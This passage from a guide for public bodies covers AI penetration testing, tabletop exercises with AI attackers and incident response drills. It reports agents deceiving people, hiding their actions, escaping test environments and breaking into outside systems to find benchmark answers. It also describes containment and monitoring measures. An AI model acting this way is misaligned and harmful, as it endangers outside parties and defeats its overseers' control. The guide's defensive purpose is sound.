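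- Personal data: whether the agent may open real records, how much it may copy as proof and when the tester will delete the copies. One record, or a count of records, is usually proof enough.
- Data for the model provider: which outputs the tester may send to the company that runs the model, how long that company keeps them and whether it may train on them.
- Hours: the times when the agent may run. It can work all night, but it should run only while someone who can stop it is awake and watching.
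- Contacts: a number on each side that somebody always answers, and a way for the blue team's manager to check whether an alarm comes from the test. Otherwise the team may dismiss a real intruder who arrives in the same week.
- Power to stop: at least two named people who can each end the test without asking anyone else, and the steps that end it. These should include cancelling the agent's credentials as well as closing the program.

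The entry on the model provider has no close equivalent in an ordinary penetration test. If the model runs on the provider's servers, any password or case file in the output of the agent's commands is sent outside the public body. Testing in a staging environment with invented records avoids most of this problem. Running a model on the tester's own hardware also keeps the data from the provider, but that model will probably be weaker than the best commercial ones.

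The provider may also refuse the material. In a list of readiness questions, SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks whether an organisation could switch to computing capacity it controls if its provider refused files during an incident. The same question applies to a tester whose model starts refusing requests on the second day of a five-day contract.

### The UK incident of July 2026

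While comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, AISI ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked in a virtual machine that separated it from AISI's other systems. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

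On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team started checking the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where developers share code. AISI declared an incident, stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines.

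They then reviewed the transcripts of all 122 runs, using both software and expert readers. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent invented several people and used them to press a project's maintainer to accept the malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Agents also sent messages and files to real people and left instructions where other AI systems might act on them. One agent posted an offer to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

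The maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only inside an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but conceded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left, contacted others affected and said it intended METR to carry out an independent review.

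By these figures, Mythos 5 left the agreed scope in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. Neither rate is a reliable forecast, because all the runs came from one evaluation with unusual settings, and some were connected, with agents picking up what earlier agents had left behind.

The one-hour containment offers limited reassurance because the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alarm. The alarm came from general network monitoring, as AISI had no monitoring of the evaluation itself. An hour is also nearly a fifth of the time GPT-6.2 Astra later took for its fastest takeover of the Zero Energy range.

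#### Causes and changes

AISI's own list of causes has four parts:

- The agents were persistent and explored routes that their operators had not intended.
- The task was hard, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the intended scope.
- The internet was open, and AISI had no purpose-built monitoring. It had granted access so that agents could download tools, and had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved.
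- Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. Such instructions had not clearly been necessary for models whose training was meant to make them behave well.

The faulty prompts only partly explain the behavior, because some agents acted the same way when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI also couldn't be certain whether an agent was treating its targets as real or as part of a fictional test.

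AISI's October 2026 follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack on the open-source project. An explicit ban in the prompt might have helped, but the agents kept looking for other routes, which is a good reason not to depend on one.

AISI is adding the fine-grained network controls it already used in all its other evaluations to its cyber ranges, and it now requires a justification each time internet access is allowed. It is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen, and extra checks that a task is correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route. It is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

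### A checklist for the test environment

AISI's agents already had internet access, so they did not break out of their environment. An OpenAI test that same month shows that blocking internet access may not be enough. According to a July 2026 notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, with safeguards off, on a benchmark that measures maximum cyber skill. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw they had found in software that OpenAI hosted, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for the benchmark's solution.

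The two cases suggest the following checks before an agent starts:

1. Internet access needs a reason each time. The default is none. If the agent needs tools, the tester downloads them beforehand and puts them on a local server. If it must reach an outside site, someone writes down why and opens only that address.
2. Someone watches live. A person follows the agent's commands and traffic during the run, as human observers did in the Stanford study of ARTEMIS, and automatic alerts cover what that person misses. ASD also recommends a means of interrupting the agent, which the tester should try out before the first run.
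3. The task has an acceptable ending. On a cyber range, a person can check that the intended route works. In a penetration test nobody knows whether a way in exists, so the instructions should tell the agent that "no way in found" is a valid result and give it a time at which to stop.
4. The prohibitions are explicit. They should rule out contacting real people, creating accounts on outside services, changing anyone else's code and leaving material for other agents, as well as anything specific to the system, such as restarting the old case-file server.
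5. Technical limits hold even if the agent ignores its instructions. The agent gets a separate network, a firewall that blocks out-of-scope addresses, accounts with the fewest permissions that the task allows and credentials that expire when the test ends. High-impact actions wait for a person's approval.

The technical limits matter most. A public body with time to check only one thing should ask the tester what technical control would stop the agent if it tried to reach the live system, and should not let the agent start if the only safeguard is an instruction in the prompt.

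### What the October 2026 US guidance adds

Johnson writes that Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies reported incidents like those at OpenAI and AISI, in which models left test environments and hacked real organisations or websites over the summer. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's preferred term for AI, so the guidance is not limited to future superhuman systems. Its ten practices are voluntary and primarily intended for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but they are well suited to a public body's AI penetration test.

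Much of the advice matches the checklist, including minimal access, a strict list of permitted network addresses and clear rules of engagement in the agent's instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA also tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the test environment itself. The tester's own servers therefore need a security review before the agent is deployed. The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure, which the tester discards after each run so that nothing carries over to the next agent.

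The agencies define a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that breaks the operator's limits, and a "near-miss" as an event that posed a foreseeable risk of one. A contract can borrow both definitions and require the tester to report near-misses, which a firm might otherwise keep to itself. The agencies also want organisations to decide in advance how they will respond to set scenarios, and to automate those responses where they can. For example, software could cut the connection as soon as the agent contacts an address outside the list, without waiting for the observer to act.

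Johnson reads the guidance as a caution against relying solely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain the model under test. METR's president had told Congress that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI for this, because people can't read so much data. A penetration test with a few agents produces far less data, so a public body can reasonably insist on a human observer. The guidance also calls for senior executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart, after hearing the risks. Before a restart, operators should verify and strengthen containment. In a public body, this probably means the official who signed the authorisation must also approve any restart.

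One practice, stricter than current habits in penetration testing, allows AI systems to red-team an organisation's controls on agents only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. It is written for tests of those controls, and the agencies list AI red-teaming of critical systems as an area for future work. A public body that applied the same rule to its penetration tests would keep agents off live ambulance dispatch and payment systems, and use a staging environment or a human tester for those systems. That seems right until there is better evidence about how often agents leave their scope.

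The agencies also recommend a channel for outsiders to report an agent's behaviour. A public body may need to use another organisation's channel, since an agent from that organisation's test could stray into its network. The SANS Institute suggests checking whether the incident response plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call and what to request.

### Limits and realism

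Every limit on the tester rules out something a real intruder could do. In *Train as you fight* (2026), Ian West and Keith Gologorsky argue that government agencies need realistic, military-style exercises to expose blind spots before an attack does. AISI similarly left the internet open because a capable human attacker would have access to it. Storm-0940 reached its victims through a supplier, and a test that excludes every supplier will miss that route.

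The objection is strongest for limits on where the agent may go, but testers can recover much of the loss by building substitutes. An agent that may not contact the real backup supplier can attack a mock supplier in the staging environment, and one that may not e-mail real staff can write to invented mailboxes that the test team answers. Substitutes cost money and never fully match the real thing, because a mock supplier has only the faults its builders thought of. The public body can use a human tester for whatever the substitutes can't cover, since a human is easier to hold to a supplier's conditions.

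If the agent has to wait twenty minutes for a person to approve each important step, the test no longer shows how fast an attack would move. Organisers can measure speed without approvals on a cyber range, which the public does not rely on, and require approvals on systems the public does rely on. Logging, expiring credentials and a working stop button barely reduce realism, so there is little reason to leave them out.

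Open internet access is harder to justify for a public body than for a research institute. AISI wanted to find out the most that a model could do, so unexpected results were useful. A licensing agency wants to know whether someone can reach its case files, and if its test sent malicious code to an outsider, it would have to explain why. The agency should start with tight limits and loosen them one at a time, each time after a run in which the agent stayed within them. It should also list the attack routes that the limits closed, so that readers of the results know these were not tested.

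## Running a tabletop exercise with an AI attacker

A tabletop exercise needs few of the technical limits that a live test needs, because no agent has access to a working system. Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-derived recommendations for designing and facilitating tabletop crisis exercises*, asked 16 researchers and practitioners what makes these exercises effective. After three rounds, the experts agreed on 29 of the 40 features they had listed. They stressed clear objectives, good facilitation and a proper debriefing. These findings are professional opinion, since exercise design is hard to test experimentally.

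An AI attacker shortens the time that players have for each decision. If a model picks the attacker's moves, the organisers also lose some control, because they no longer know what will happen next.

### Setting the aim

The aim of the exercise should be a question it can answer. The fictional licensing agency, for example, could ask whether anyone on duty at night has the authority to disconnect its backup supplier. "Raising awareness of AI threats" is a poor aim because almost any discussion would meet it. Planners can also ask whether the discussion would be the same if the attackers were human and took two weeks. If so, they can leave the AI out and run a simpler exercise.

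Some official exercises with "AI" in the title had aims that most public bodies don't share. In June 2024 CISA held the US federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts from agencies and technology companies spent four hours on an incident in which an AI-enabled system was the target, not the attacker. The main aim was to work out how government and industry would share information. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, said the exercise helped each side learn whom to contact in the other, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). A second exercise tested CISA's draft information-sharing playbook and included infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. CISA offers the first scenario for reuse. It would suit a department worried about its own chatbot, but not a test of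 how officials would handle an AI intruder in the payroll system.

The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a half-day exercise at the Pentagon in April 2026, to which the Army invited 14 senior executives from technology and security companies. In the scenario, an adversary used AI to launch continuous, adapting attacks on Army networks faster than human defenders could respond. The executives had to identify existing AI tools that would help. This is a reasonable way to collect ideas from suppliers, but it doesn't test how the Army's own staff would respond, and most of the players worked for companies with something to sell.

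### Choosing the players

The players should be the people who would make the decisions in a real attack, including at night. Planners tend to invite directors and leave out the on-call analyst, who may be the only person awake for the first hour of a fast attack. The licensing agency could have its analyst and a duty manager play from the start, and bring in the director only when the scenario reaches the time the director would realistically answer the phone. Until then, the others have to find out what they are authorized to do without the director.

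Suppliers should send someone too, particularly if the attacker starts with a supplier's credentials. Legal and communications staff are also useful, but they can join later if the opening decisions are technical. West and Gologorsky write that exercises revealed internal and external contacts missing from their own documented reporting process. They also suggest checking that the list for calling staff back to work is current. A planner can do some of this checking before the exercise by ringing every number in the response plan.

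People speak more freely without an audience. When members of the US Congress played a game against an AI agent in July 2026, the organisers let reporters hear the opening remarks and then asked them to leave, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). After the opening remarks, a public body can likewise ask its press office, its elected members or anyone else to leave if their presence would make a manager reluctant to admit that a plan doesn't work.

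### Writing the scenario

The most useful published scenario for senior officials comes from RAND Europe, a policy research institute, which developed it with AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members over two turns.

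In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyber attacks. The state had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure of governance and damaging a strategic asset. But the government at least had a company to put pressure on.

In the second turn, a competing open-weight model appeared with the same capabilities and few safety constraints. Anyone could download it and run it on their own machines, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer would no longer stop the attacks. Officials had to turn to measures that didn't depend on a company's cooperation, such as protecting critical infrastructure and working with allies.

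Other planners can use this structure without the national politics. The players find a response in the first turn, and the organisers make it unavailable in the second. At the licensing agency, the players might rely on an outside incident response firm in the first turn, then learn in the second that the firm is busy with the supplier's other customers. The second turn shows whether the agency has a backup plan, which a single turn could easily miss.

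#### What the European officials lacked

Shamir and colleagues found several gaps. Officials had no agreed threshold at which a wave of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed government systems and critical infrastructure were, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. Governments could not independently judge the model's risks and had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them.

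Communication was also a problem. The officials thought giving specific, practical information to the organisations most at risk would be more useful than issuing a broad public warning or staying silent. They also wanted international cooperation, but negotiations were too slow for the crisis.

Three groups in three countries are better evidence than one, but they all played a scenario by the same organisers, and some of the findings follow from its design. For example, the groups discussed state-backed AI companies because the scenario was about one. The missing threshold and the missing baseline depend less on the scenario, and I expect many smaller public bodies lack them too.

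A planner can look for both gaps in their own agency before the exercise. A threshold might be a rule that the analyst calls the director as soon as an unexplained administrator account appears, without waiting for proof of theft. A baseline might be a single page that lists the systems reachable from the internet, the suppliers with access and the services that the public can't do without. If the IT team can't produce that page during a month of planning, the planner can record that as the first finding.

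A small authority can adapt an existing scenario instead of writing its own from scratch. CISA's tabletop packages include scenarios in which a cyber attack has physical effects. A planner can keep the events and replace the timeline with one from the attacker profile.

### Letting an AI agent choose the attacker's moves

In the European exercises, the organisers decided what happened in each turn. Organisers can instead let an AI agent respond to the players. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, did this on 21 July 2026 in a game for members of two committees of the US House of Representatives. An earlier CSIS article, *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, argued for AI opponents partly because Chinese or Russian players with government connections are hard to recruit.

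CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a tabletop exercise in which a custom AI agent of the same name played Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The scenario began in the summer of 2027 with a Chinese military exercise that effectively quarantined Taiwan. The Chinese side aimed to delay US forces by attacking the transport networks they would need. Members of Congress, playing the US government, had to decide what to defend.

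Each side had a limited number of tokens to place on ten attack surfaces. Five were in conventional transport: roads, airports, freight rail, ports and the tracking of ships at sea. The other five were in what CSIS calls the emerging AI layer: misinformation, attacks on credentials, tampering with sensors, software that optimises logistics, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. A side won a surface if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

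The game had three moves:

1. The US team spread its defences across traditional infrastructure and the newer AI-related surfaces. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days, while rail and aviation kept running.
2. The US team protected the main transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed. Red Kraken attacked the ports again and also went after logistics software and the IT services that connect shippers, carriers and terminals.
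3. The US team kept defending a wide range of surfaces. Red Kraken turned to undefended AI-enabled logistics software and tried to corrupt the data behind cargo schedules and routes.

By the third move, the attacker had shifted from stopping the ports to corrupting the information people used to run them. A scripted attacker could have done this only if the scriptwriter had guessed which services the US team would leave open.

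#### How the token rule works

CSIS's account gives no token totals, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose each side has 30 tokens and the defenders put three on each of the ten surfaces. An attacker who can see this needs six tokens to lead by three on any surface, so 30 tokens are enough for five surfaces. The defenders win the other five by three tokens to none. The score is level, but the attacker has chosen which surfaces to take, probably including the ones that matter most.

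The defenders would lose at least five surfaces to this attacker however they arranged their 30 tokens. The five weakest surfaces can hold at most 15 tokens, half of the defenders' total. The attacker therefore needs at most 30 tokens to take them: up to 15 to match the defenders and another 15 to lead by three on each surface.

The defenders can, however, influence which surfaces they lose. If they put 12 tokens on the ports and two on each of the other nine surfaces, the attacker must spend 15 tokens, half its total, to win the ports. If the attacker ignores the ports, it can win six of the other surfaces with five tokens each. The defenders then lose one more surface than before but keep the ports. A licensing agency faces the same choice when it decides whether to spend most of its security budget on the case files or divide it equally among all its systems.

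Much of the attacker's advantage comes from moving second. If the attacker couldn't see the defences and it too spread its tokens evenly, there would be three tokens against three everywhere and neither side would win anything. In the CSIS game, the US team set up its defences first and the agent responded. Real intruders learn a lot by probing a network, but they don't get a complete list of what the defenders have protected. An organiser who uses an AI attacker should decide what it could plausibly have found out by each turn and give it only that information.

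Tokens also simplify how defences work, because each token protects only one surface, while stronger sign-in checks on every account might protect several. The rule is good for making people set priorities, but not for working out how much a real defence should cost.

#### Whether the agent behaved like Beijing

CSIS writes that the game showed how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from one game of three moves, and CSIS reports no independent measure of how closely the agent's choices matched those of Chinese planners.

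CSIS points out that the attacks on ports resembled the work of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that has infiltrated American infrastructure, and that another group, Silk Typhoon, had set a precedent for the move against logistics software. But an agent trained on documented Chinese operations should produce similar moves. A fairer test would hold some operations back from the training material and check whether the agent could anticipate them. Even then, the test would cover only operations that somebody had detected and made public.

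The agent's material also included CSIS's own studies of cyber strategy, so its moves may partly reflect what CSIS already believed. The scoring rule rewards attacks on weakly defended surfaces, so a competent player of any nationality would have tended to choose them. CSIS also has an interest in the result, since the article recommends that Congress fund games with AI agents and work with think tanks like CSIS.

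The players seem to have found the agent convincing. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) quotes Representative Michael McCaul, who led the members' side, calling it "essentially like a trained AI agent of foreign power". But his impression after an afternoon of play doesn't show whether the agent was accurate.

An earlier game checked its AI opponent more thoroughly. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes an exercise that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in November 2025. Fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives played five turns of an Arctic crisis against a Russia played by ChatGPT 4.0, an off-the-shelf model that was already old. The attachés and outside specialists on Russia then assessed how plausible the model's behaviour was.

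They found that the model kept up coherent pressure and created dilemmas that divided the allies. For example, when Norway tried to board a Russian drilling platform, the model responded with armed coast guard ships, a protest at the United Nations, a ban on oil exports and staged media footage. But it was too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat or took the disproportionate risks that the specialists considered typical of the Kremlin, and some participants thought it would have escalated whatever NATO did. Wolfe attributes part of this caution to the organisers' instructions, which penalised escalation and said little about how Russia's leader makes decisions. A newer model might do better, but the same instructions could make it too cautious as well.

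The best defence of Red Kraken is that it doesn't need to be a faithful copy, because an opponent that adapts will look for whatever the players have neglected. The US team left commercial logistics software undefended, which was a gap in its thinking whether or not Beijing would have used it. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) adds that the experts in the Wallace study, which Epstein co-authored, declined to call fidelity essential.

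I find this a persuasive reason to use an adaptive agent to find gaps. It doesn't help much in deciding which gap to close first, because that depends on what real attackers are likely to do. A public body can use the incidents in its attacker profile to rank the gaps found in the game. It should not present the game to its minister as a prediction of what China will do.

### Injects and pace

In an ordinary tabletop exercise, the facilitator often waits for the players to finish talking before introducing the next inject. Against a fast attacker, delay should leave the players worse off. The simplest method is to display a scenario clock, give the players a fixed time for each decision, perhaps ten minutes, and continue the attack if they haven't decided by then.

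The licensing agency's attacker profile could produce these injects for a session of about three hours:

| Scenario time | Inject | Decision for the players |
|---|---|---|
| 17:55 | An alarm shows the backup supplier's credentials signing in from an unfamiliar place | Is this an emergency, and who has to know? |
| 18:45 | Failed sign-ins appear on staff accounts and on the public portal | Which of the three routes does one analyst look at first? |
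| 19:30 | Nobody answers the supplier's helpdesk line | Will they disconnect the supplier without its agreement and lose tonight's backup? |
| 20:30 | An unknown administrator's account switches off a security tool | Will they shut down e-mail and documents for 900 staff? |
| 21:15 | The attacker stalls, trying credentials that don't work | Do they use the pause to investigate or to cut off more access? |
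| 03:30 | A ransom demand arrives with a sample of licence holders' records | Who informs the public, and what can they truthfully say? |

The facilitator should change the later injects if the players do well. If they disconnect the supplier at 18:00, the attacker shouldn't gain administrator rights at 20:30 by the same route, or the players will conclude that their decisions don't matter. The attacker could instead try one of its other two routes and gain those rights later.

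When a model chooses the attacker's moves, the facilitator should read each one before the players see it. The facilitator can ask for two or three possible moves, have a technical adviser strike out any that couldn't happen on the agency's systems, and keep the scripted inject ready in case the model fails or refuses. The organisers should also rehearse the whole sequence a few days before the exercise. They can replace real system names and known weaknesses with invented ones so that no sensitive details reach the model's provider.

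Some of the attachés in Wolfe's exercise felt persistently pressured by the speed of the AI's replies. That pressure can be useful, but organisers shouldn't confuse the time a model takes to write a move with the time an attacker would take to carry it out. The scenario clock should follow the attacker profile even when the model answers in seconds.

Constant pressure can also get in the way of learning. Officials who have never done an exercise may need to stop and ask what an administrator's account is. They could play the first turn without a time limit and the second with one, then discuss the difference.

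### Deciding whether a move works

A referee has to rule on whether an attack succeeds or a defence holds. Wargamers call this adjudication, and it gives the referee a great deal of power over what the players learn. Epstein describes three traditional methods. Under rigid adjudication, fixed rules determine the result, as with Red Kraken's three-token lead. Under free adjudication, the referee uses professional judgement. Under semi-rigid adjudication, the referee starts from the rules but may depart from them.

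Organisers who use a model as the attacker may also want one as the referee. Epstein tested how consistent AI referees are, using 378 player actions from nine games about the aftermath of OpenAI's July 2026 incident. The players followed a fixed script, and each action succeeded or failed on the roll of a 20-sided die. Epstein kept the rolls the same and changed only how the referee set the number to beat. When the same AI judged the same actions again, 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes changed under the semi-rigid method of setting that number, and 14 to 16 per cent changed under the free method. The choice between Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mattered less, adding about three percentage points, a difference too small for nine games to confirm.

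If those rates applied to a tabletop exercise with 20 rulings, about three would come out differently on a second run under free adjudication, and about one under the semi-rigid method. One changed ruling could decide whether the attacker reaches the case files. The real rates may well differ, since Epstein's game was not about defending a network. It is not surprising that rulings vary less when the referee starts from a written rule, but consistent rulings can still be wrong.

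For most public bodies, the best referee is a person who knows the systems and has a short table of rulings prepared in advance. For example, one ruling might be that if the players cancel the supplier's credentials before 20:30, the attacker loses that route and needs two more hours. The referee can overrule the table but has to give a reason aloud. Epstein mentions a practitioners' rule of thumb that players accept defeat if they understand why they lost.

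The model that plays the attacker should not also judge whether its attacks succeed, just as a human player wouldn't referee their own moves. Research that Epstein cites found that AI judges tend to favour text they wrote themselves.

### Taking notes

With an AI attacker, the notes have to record what the players knew when they made each decision and how much scenario time they used, because a good decision may have come too late. It helps to have one person write down the discussion and another log the moves and rulings.

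The log should contain the name and version of the model, its instructions, everything the organisers told it during play and every move it proposed, including those the facilitator rejected. Without these details, nobody can repeat the game or tell whether an odd result came from the players or from the set-up.

Wolfe also recommends recording why the agent chose each move. The model in the Arctic game had to give a rationale of two or three sentences, but it mostly described what the move would achieve. Wolfe suggests fixing the attacker's objective at the start, showing it to the person running the game, and making the agent list the alternatives it considered and why it rejected them. This would have helped with one of the model's stranger ideas, a UN-hosted environmental conference that served no clear Russian purpose. Such explanations can help spot moves that make no sense, but they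 may be inaccurate, so the notes should keep them separate from what happened in the game.

The note-taker also lists every factual claim a player makes about a system, such as "we can restore that from last night's backup", with the player's name. Nobody interrupts the game to argue about these claims, but the list is very valuable later.

### The debrief

The debrief should take place the same day, while players still remember why they made their decisions. The players speak first, and then the facilitator shows them the attacker's log so they can compare what they thought was happening with what the attacker was doing.

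For each failure, the group should ask whether it would also have happened against a slower attacker. If nobody knew who owned the backup software, the agency has an ordinary problem that it should already have fixed. If everyone knew but the approval took an hour too long, the problem is speed, and the agency may need to approve the action in advance. Officials who blame every failure on AI may buy a new product when correcting a phone list would have helped more. After the Army's exercise, the head of Army Cyber Command took away 19 items for reflection and improvement, and none of them was a specific product.

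The group should also trace each conclusion to something that happened in the game. After playing against Red Kraken, McCaul said Taiwan was ill-prepared militarily and in cyber defence. That may be true, but the players had been defending American transport networks, so the game gave little evidence for it.

An AI attacker makes it much easier to check a result by repeating the attack. The organisers can give the agent the players' recorded decisions again and see whether it attacks the same weak point in, say, five more runs. If it does so every time, the weakness probably wasn't a chance result of one session. The repeats can't show how the players would have responded to different attacks, so the organisers need new groups of people to test that. RAND took that approach in an earlier series in the United States, and *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) drew on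 four runs of a single scenario.

Each agreed change needs an owner and a date. The next exercise should test the revised plan, as CISA did with its draft playbook in a second exercise.

### What discussion cannot reveal about live systems

In a tabletop exercise, players learn about their own systems only from what people in the room believe. The port disruptions of three to five days in Red Kraken were results within a game, so planners shouldn't quote them as an estimate of how long real ports would be out of action. Similarly, the European officials could discover that they had no baseline of exposure, but discussion could not have produced one.

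The same problem affects smaller claims. A manager may honestly say that the alarm would go off, that the backup is separate from the main network, or that cancelling a supplier's credentials would affect nothing else. But the alarm may have stopped working after the last software update, the backup may share an administrator's account with the systems it protects, and the overnight payments may depend on the supplier's credentials. An adaptive AI attacker can't correct these mistakes, because its only information about the network comes from the organisers.

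Response times are just as uncertain until somebody measures them, so the note-taker's list of factual claims is one of the most useful results of the exercise. The agency can check the claims about people and timing in an incident response drill and have its penetration testers check those about accounts, backups and network boundaries. If there are too many to check, it should start with the claims that, if false, would have changed the outcome of the game.

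## Drilling incident response at the speed of an automated attack

In an incident response drill, the agency measures whether staff can do what they said they could in the tabletop exercise. Ordinary drills follow a script, but an AI agent playing the attacker reacts to what the defenders do. If staff disable one account, the agent looks for another, so they have to contain the attack while it continues.

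### A cyber range or real systems

Staff can disconnect anything on a cyber range without delaying any licences. But a range leaves out the agency's duty rota, phone list and slow approvals, which may cause most of the delay in a real attack. A drill on real systems includes them, but the agent could cause the outage that staff are practising to prevent.

Most public bodies should combine the two. The agent attacks a copy of the network on a range, and the alerts appear on the analysts' usual screens. The people, phone calls and approvals are real. On another day, with no attack running, staff disable one real account and disconnect one real network link during quiet hours to see what else stops working.

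Exercise results are more useful when the range closely resembles the agency's own network. NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise moved in this direction in 2026. According to InternetUA's *НАТО провело в Естонії найбільші кібернавчання в історії Альянсу* (2026), more than 1,800 participants practised responding to attacks on systems in their own countries, whereas participants in earlier exercises had defended invented states.

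The organisers must also seal the range off from both the internet and the systems used to run the exercise. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) set AI attackers against AI defenders on several simulated networks. When the defenders blocked them, some attackers targeted the software that hosted the range and the defender's own machine. In one run, the attacker found the defender's instructions on a shared computer and used the administrator passwords in them. An agency should give the two sides separate machines and keep the controllers' notes where the agent can't reach them.

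### Running the drill

The drill can follow this order:

1. About a week before, the organisers hold a full test run, which is also the interval in *The Concept of Cyber Defence Exercises (CDX)* (2019). They let the agent attack with nobody defending and note how long it takes to reach each stage.
2. On the day, the controllers start the agent at an hour that staff don't know. One controller watches the agent, and another logs what staff do and when.
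3. Staff respond as they would to a real attack. They may not attack the red team or the exercise equipment, and they report faults in the range to the people who run it.
4. When staff close a route, the agent carries on with whatever access it has left. If it can't find a way back, the controllers give it the next route in the attacker profile.
5. Staff restore the service from backup while the agent is still trying to get in. The controllers stop it once the service works again.

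The fourth step is easy to leave out, because a successful block feels like the end of the incident. In one experiment by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the defender blocked the attacker 48 minutes after the attack began, and the attacker then spent about six hours trying to get around the block.

### Four times to measure

The controllers need to agree beforehand when each clock starts and stops:

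| Time | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| To detect | The attacker's first action on the network | A person confirms that an alert is a real attack |
| To escalate | That confirmation | Someone with the authority to isolate the system has the facts |
| To decide | That person has the facts | They give the order to isolate |
| To contain | The order | A check shows that the attacker has lost access |

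The time to detect includes both the wait for an alert and the time spent reviewing it. The controllers should log these separately, because better monitoring shortens the wait and more analysts shorten the review. The alert may also never come, and timing that starts at the alert would miss this failure. In a UK cloud test, AISI found that one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of an AI agent's activity.

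The time to contain runs until a check confirms that the containment order worked, because an order may have no effect. In the *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* experiments, one AI defender put its blocking rules on its own computer instead of on the firewalls it was supposed to protect.

Escalation is often slow when several organisations are involved. FDD's *AI Is Outpacing NATO’s Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026) describes a three-day exercise in Poland in which Ukrainian specialists, playing the attackers, caused power cuts, flooding and a banking failure. The NATO teams defended infrastructure in two of three scenarios. But Lieutenant Colonel Yvonne Rotter, a German officer, said ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other", and participants struggled to coordinate across time zones. The AI produced disinformation and did not break into networks, but slow handovers would be just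 as damaging in an automated intrusion.

Response times also don't show what staff missed, so an agency should record both the times and the proportion of attack activity that defenders correctly detect, investigate and act on. SimSpace's *The State of Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) uses this second measure. If an agent tries three routes and the team stops one of them in 20 minutes, the time looks excellent but the proportion is only a third.

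### A worked timeline

The licensing agency's tabletop timeline was a guess. Suppose a drill now produces these figures, which are all assumed. With nobody defending, the agent takes 180 minutes from its first sign-in to gain privileged access, close to the times of the fast attacks that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reported. The first sign-in triggers an alert. The analyst takes 60 minutes to review it and 45 to escalate it, and getting permission to isolate the supplier's account takes another 90. For simplicity, the isolation itself takes no time.

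The agency needs 60 + 45 + 90 = 195 minutes, so it is 15 minutes late. The organisers can then compare possible improvements, against this attacker and against one that needs only two hours:

| Change | Agency's total | Attacker needs 180 minutes | Attacker needs 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 195 minutes | 15 late | 75 late |
| Review in 30 minutes instead of 60 | 165 minutes | 15 to spare | 45 late |
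| Escalate in 20 minutes instead of 45 | 170 minutes | 10 to spare | 50 late |
| Approve isolation in advance | 105 minutes | 75 to spare | 15 to spare |

Any one of these changes would be enough against the first attacker, but only advance approval is enough against the second, because it removes the largest delay. It may also be the cheapest change, since it takes a meeting and a signed page, while faster reviews may require more analysts.

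If the alert sounds 25 minutes after the first sign-in and disconnecting the supplier takes another 20, only 30 of the 75 spare minutes are left. The AI attacker will also be quicker in some runs than in others, so the agency should plan around the attacker's fastest run rather than the average.

### Isolation approved in advance

An advance approval should state the trigger, the action, who may take it, how long it lasts and how to undo it. The licensing agency's approval might let the on-call analyst disconnect the backup supplier for up to four hours if someone uses the supplier's credentials to sign in from an unfamiliar place and then create an administrator account. If the analyst can act alone, the agency also avoids the 45-minute escalation.

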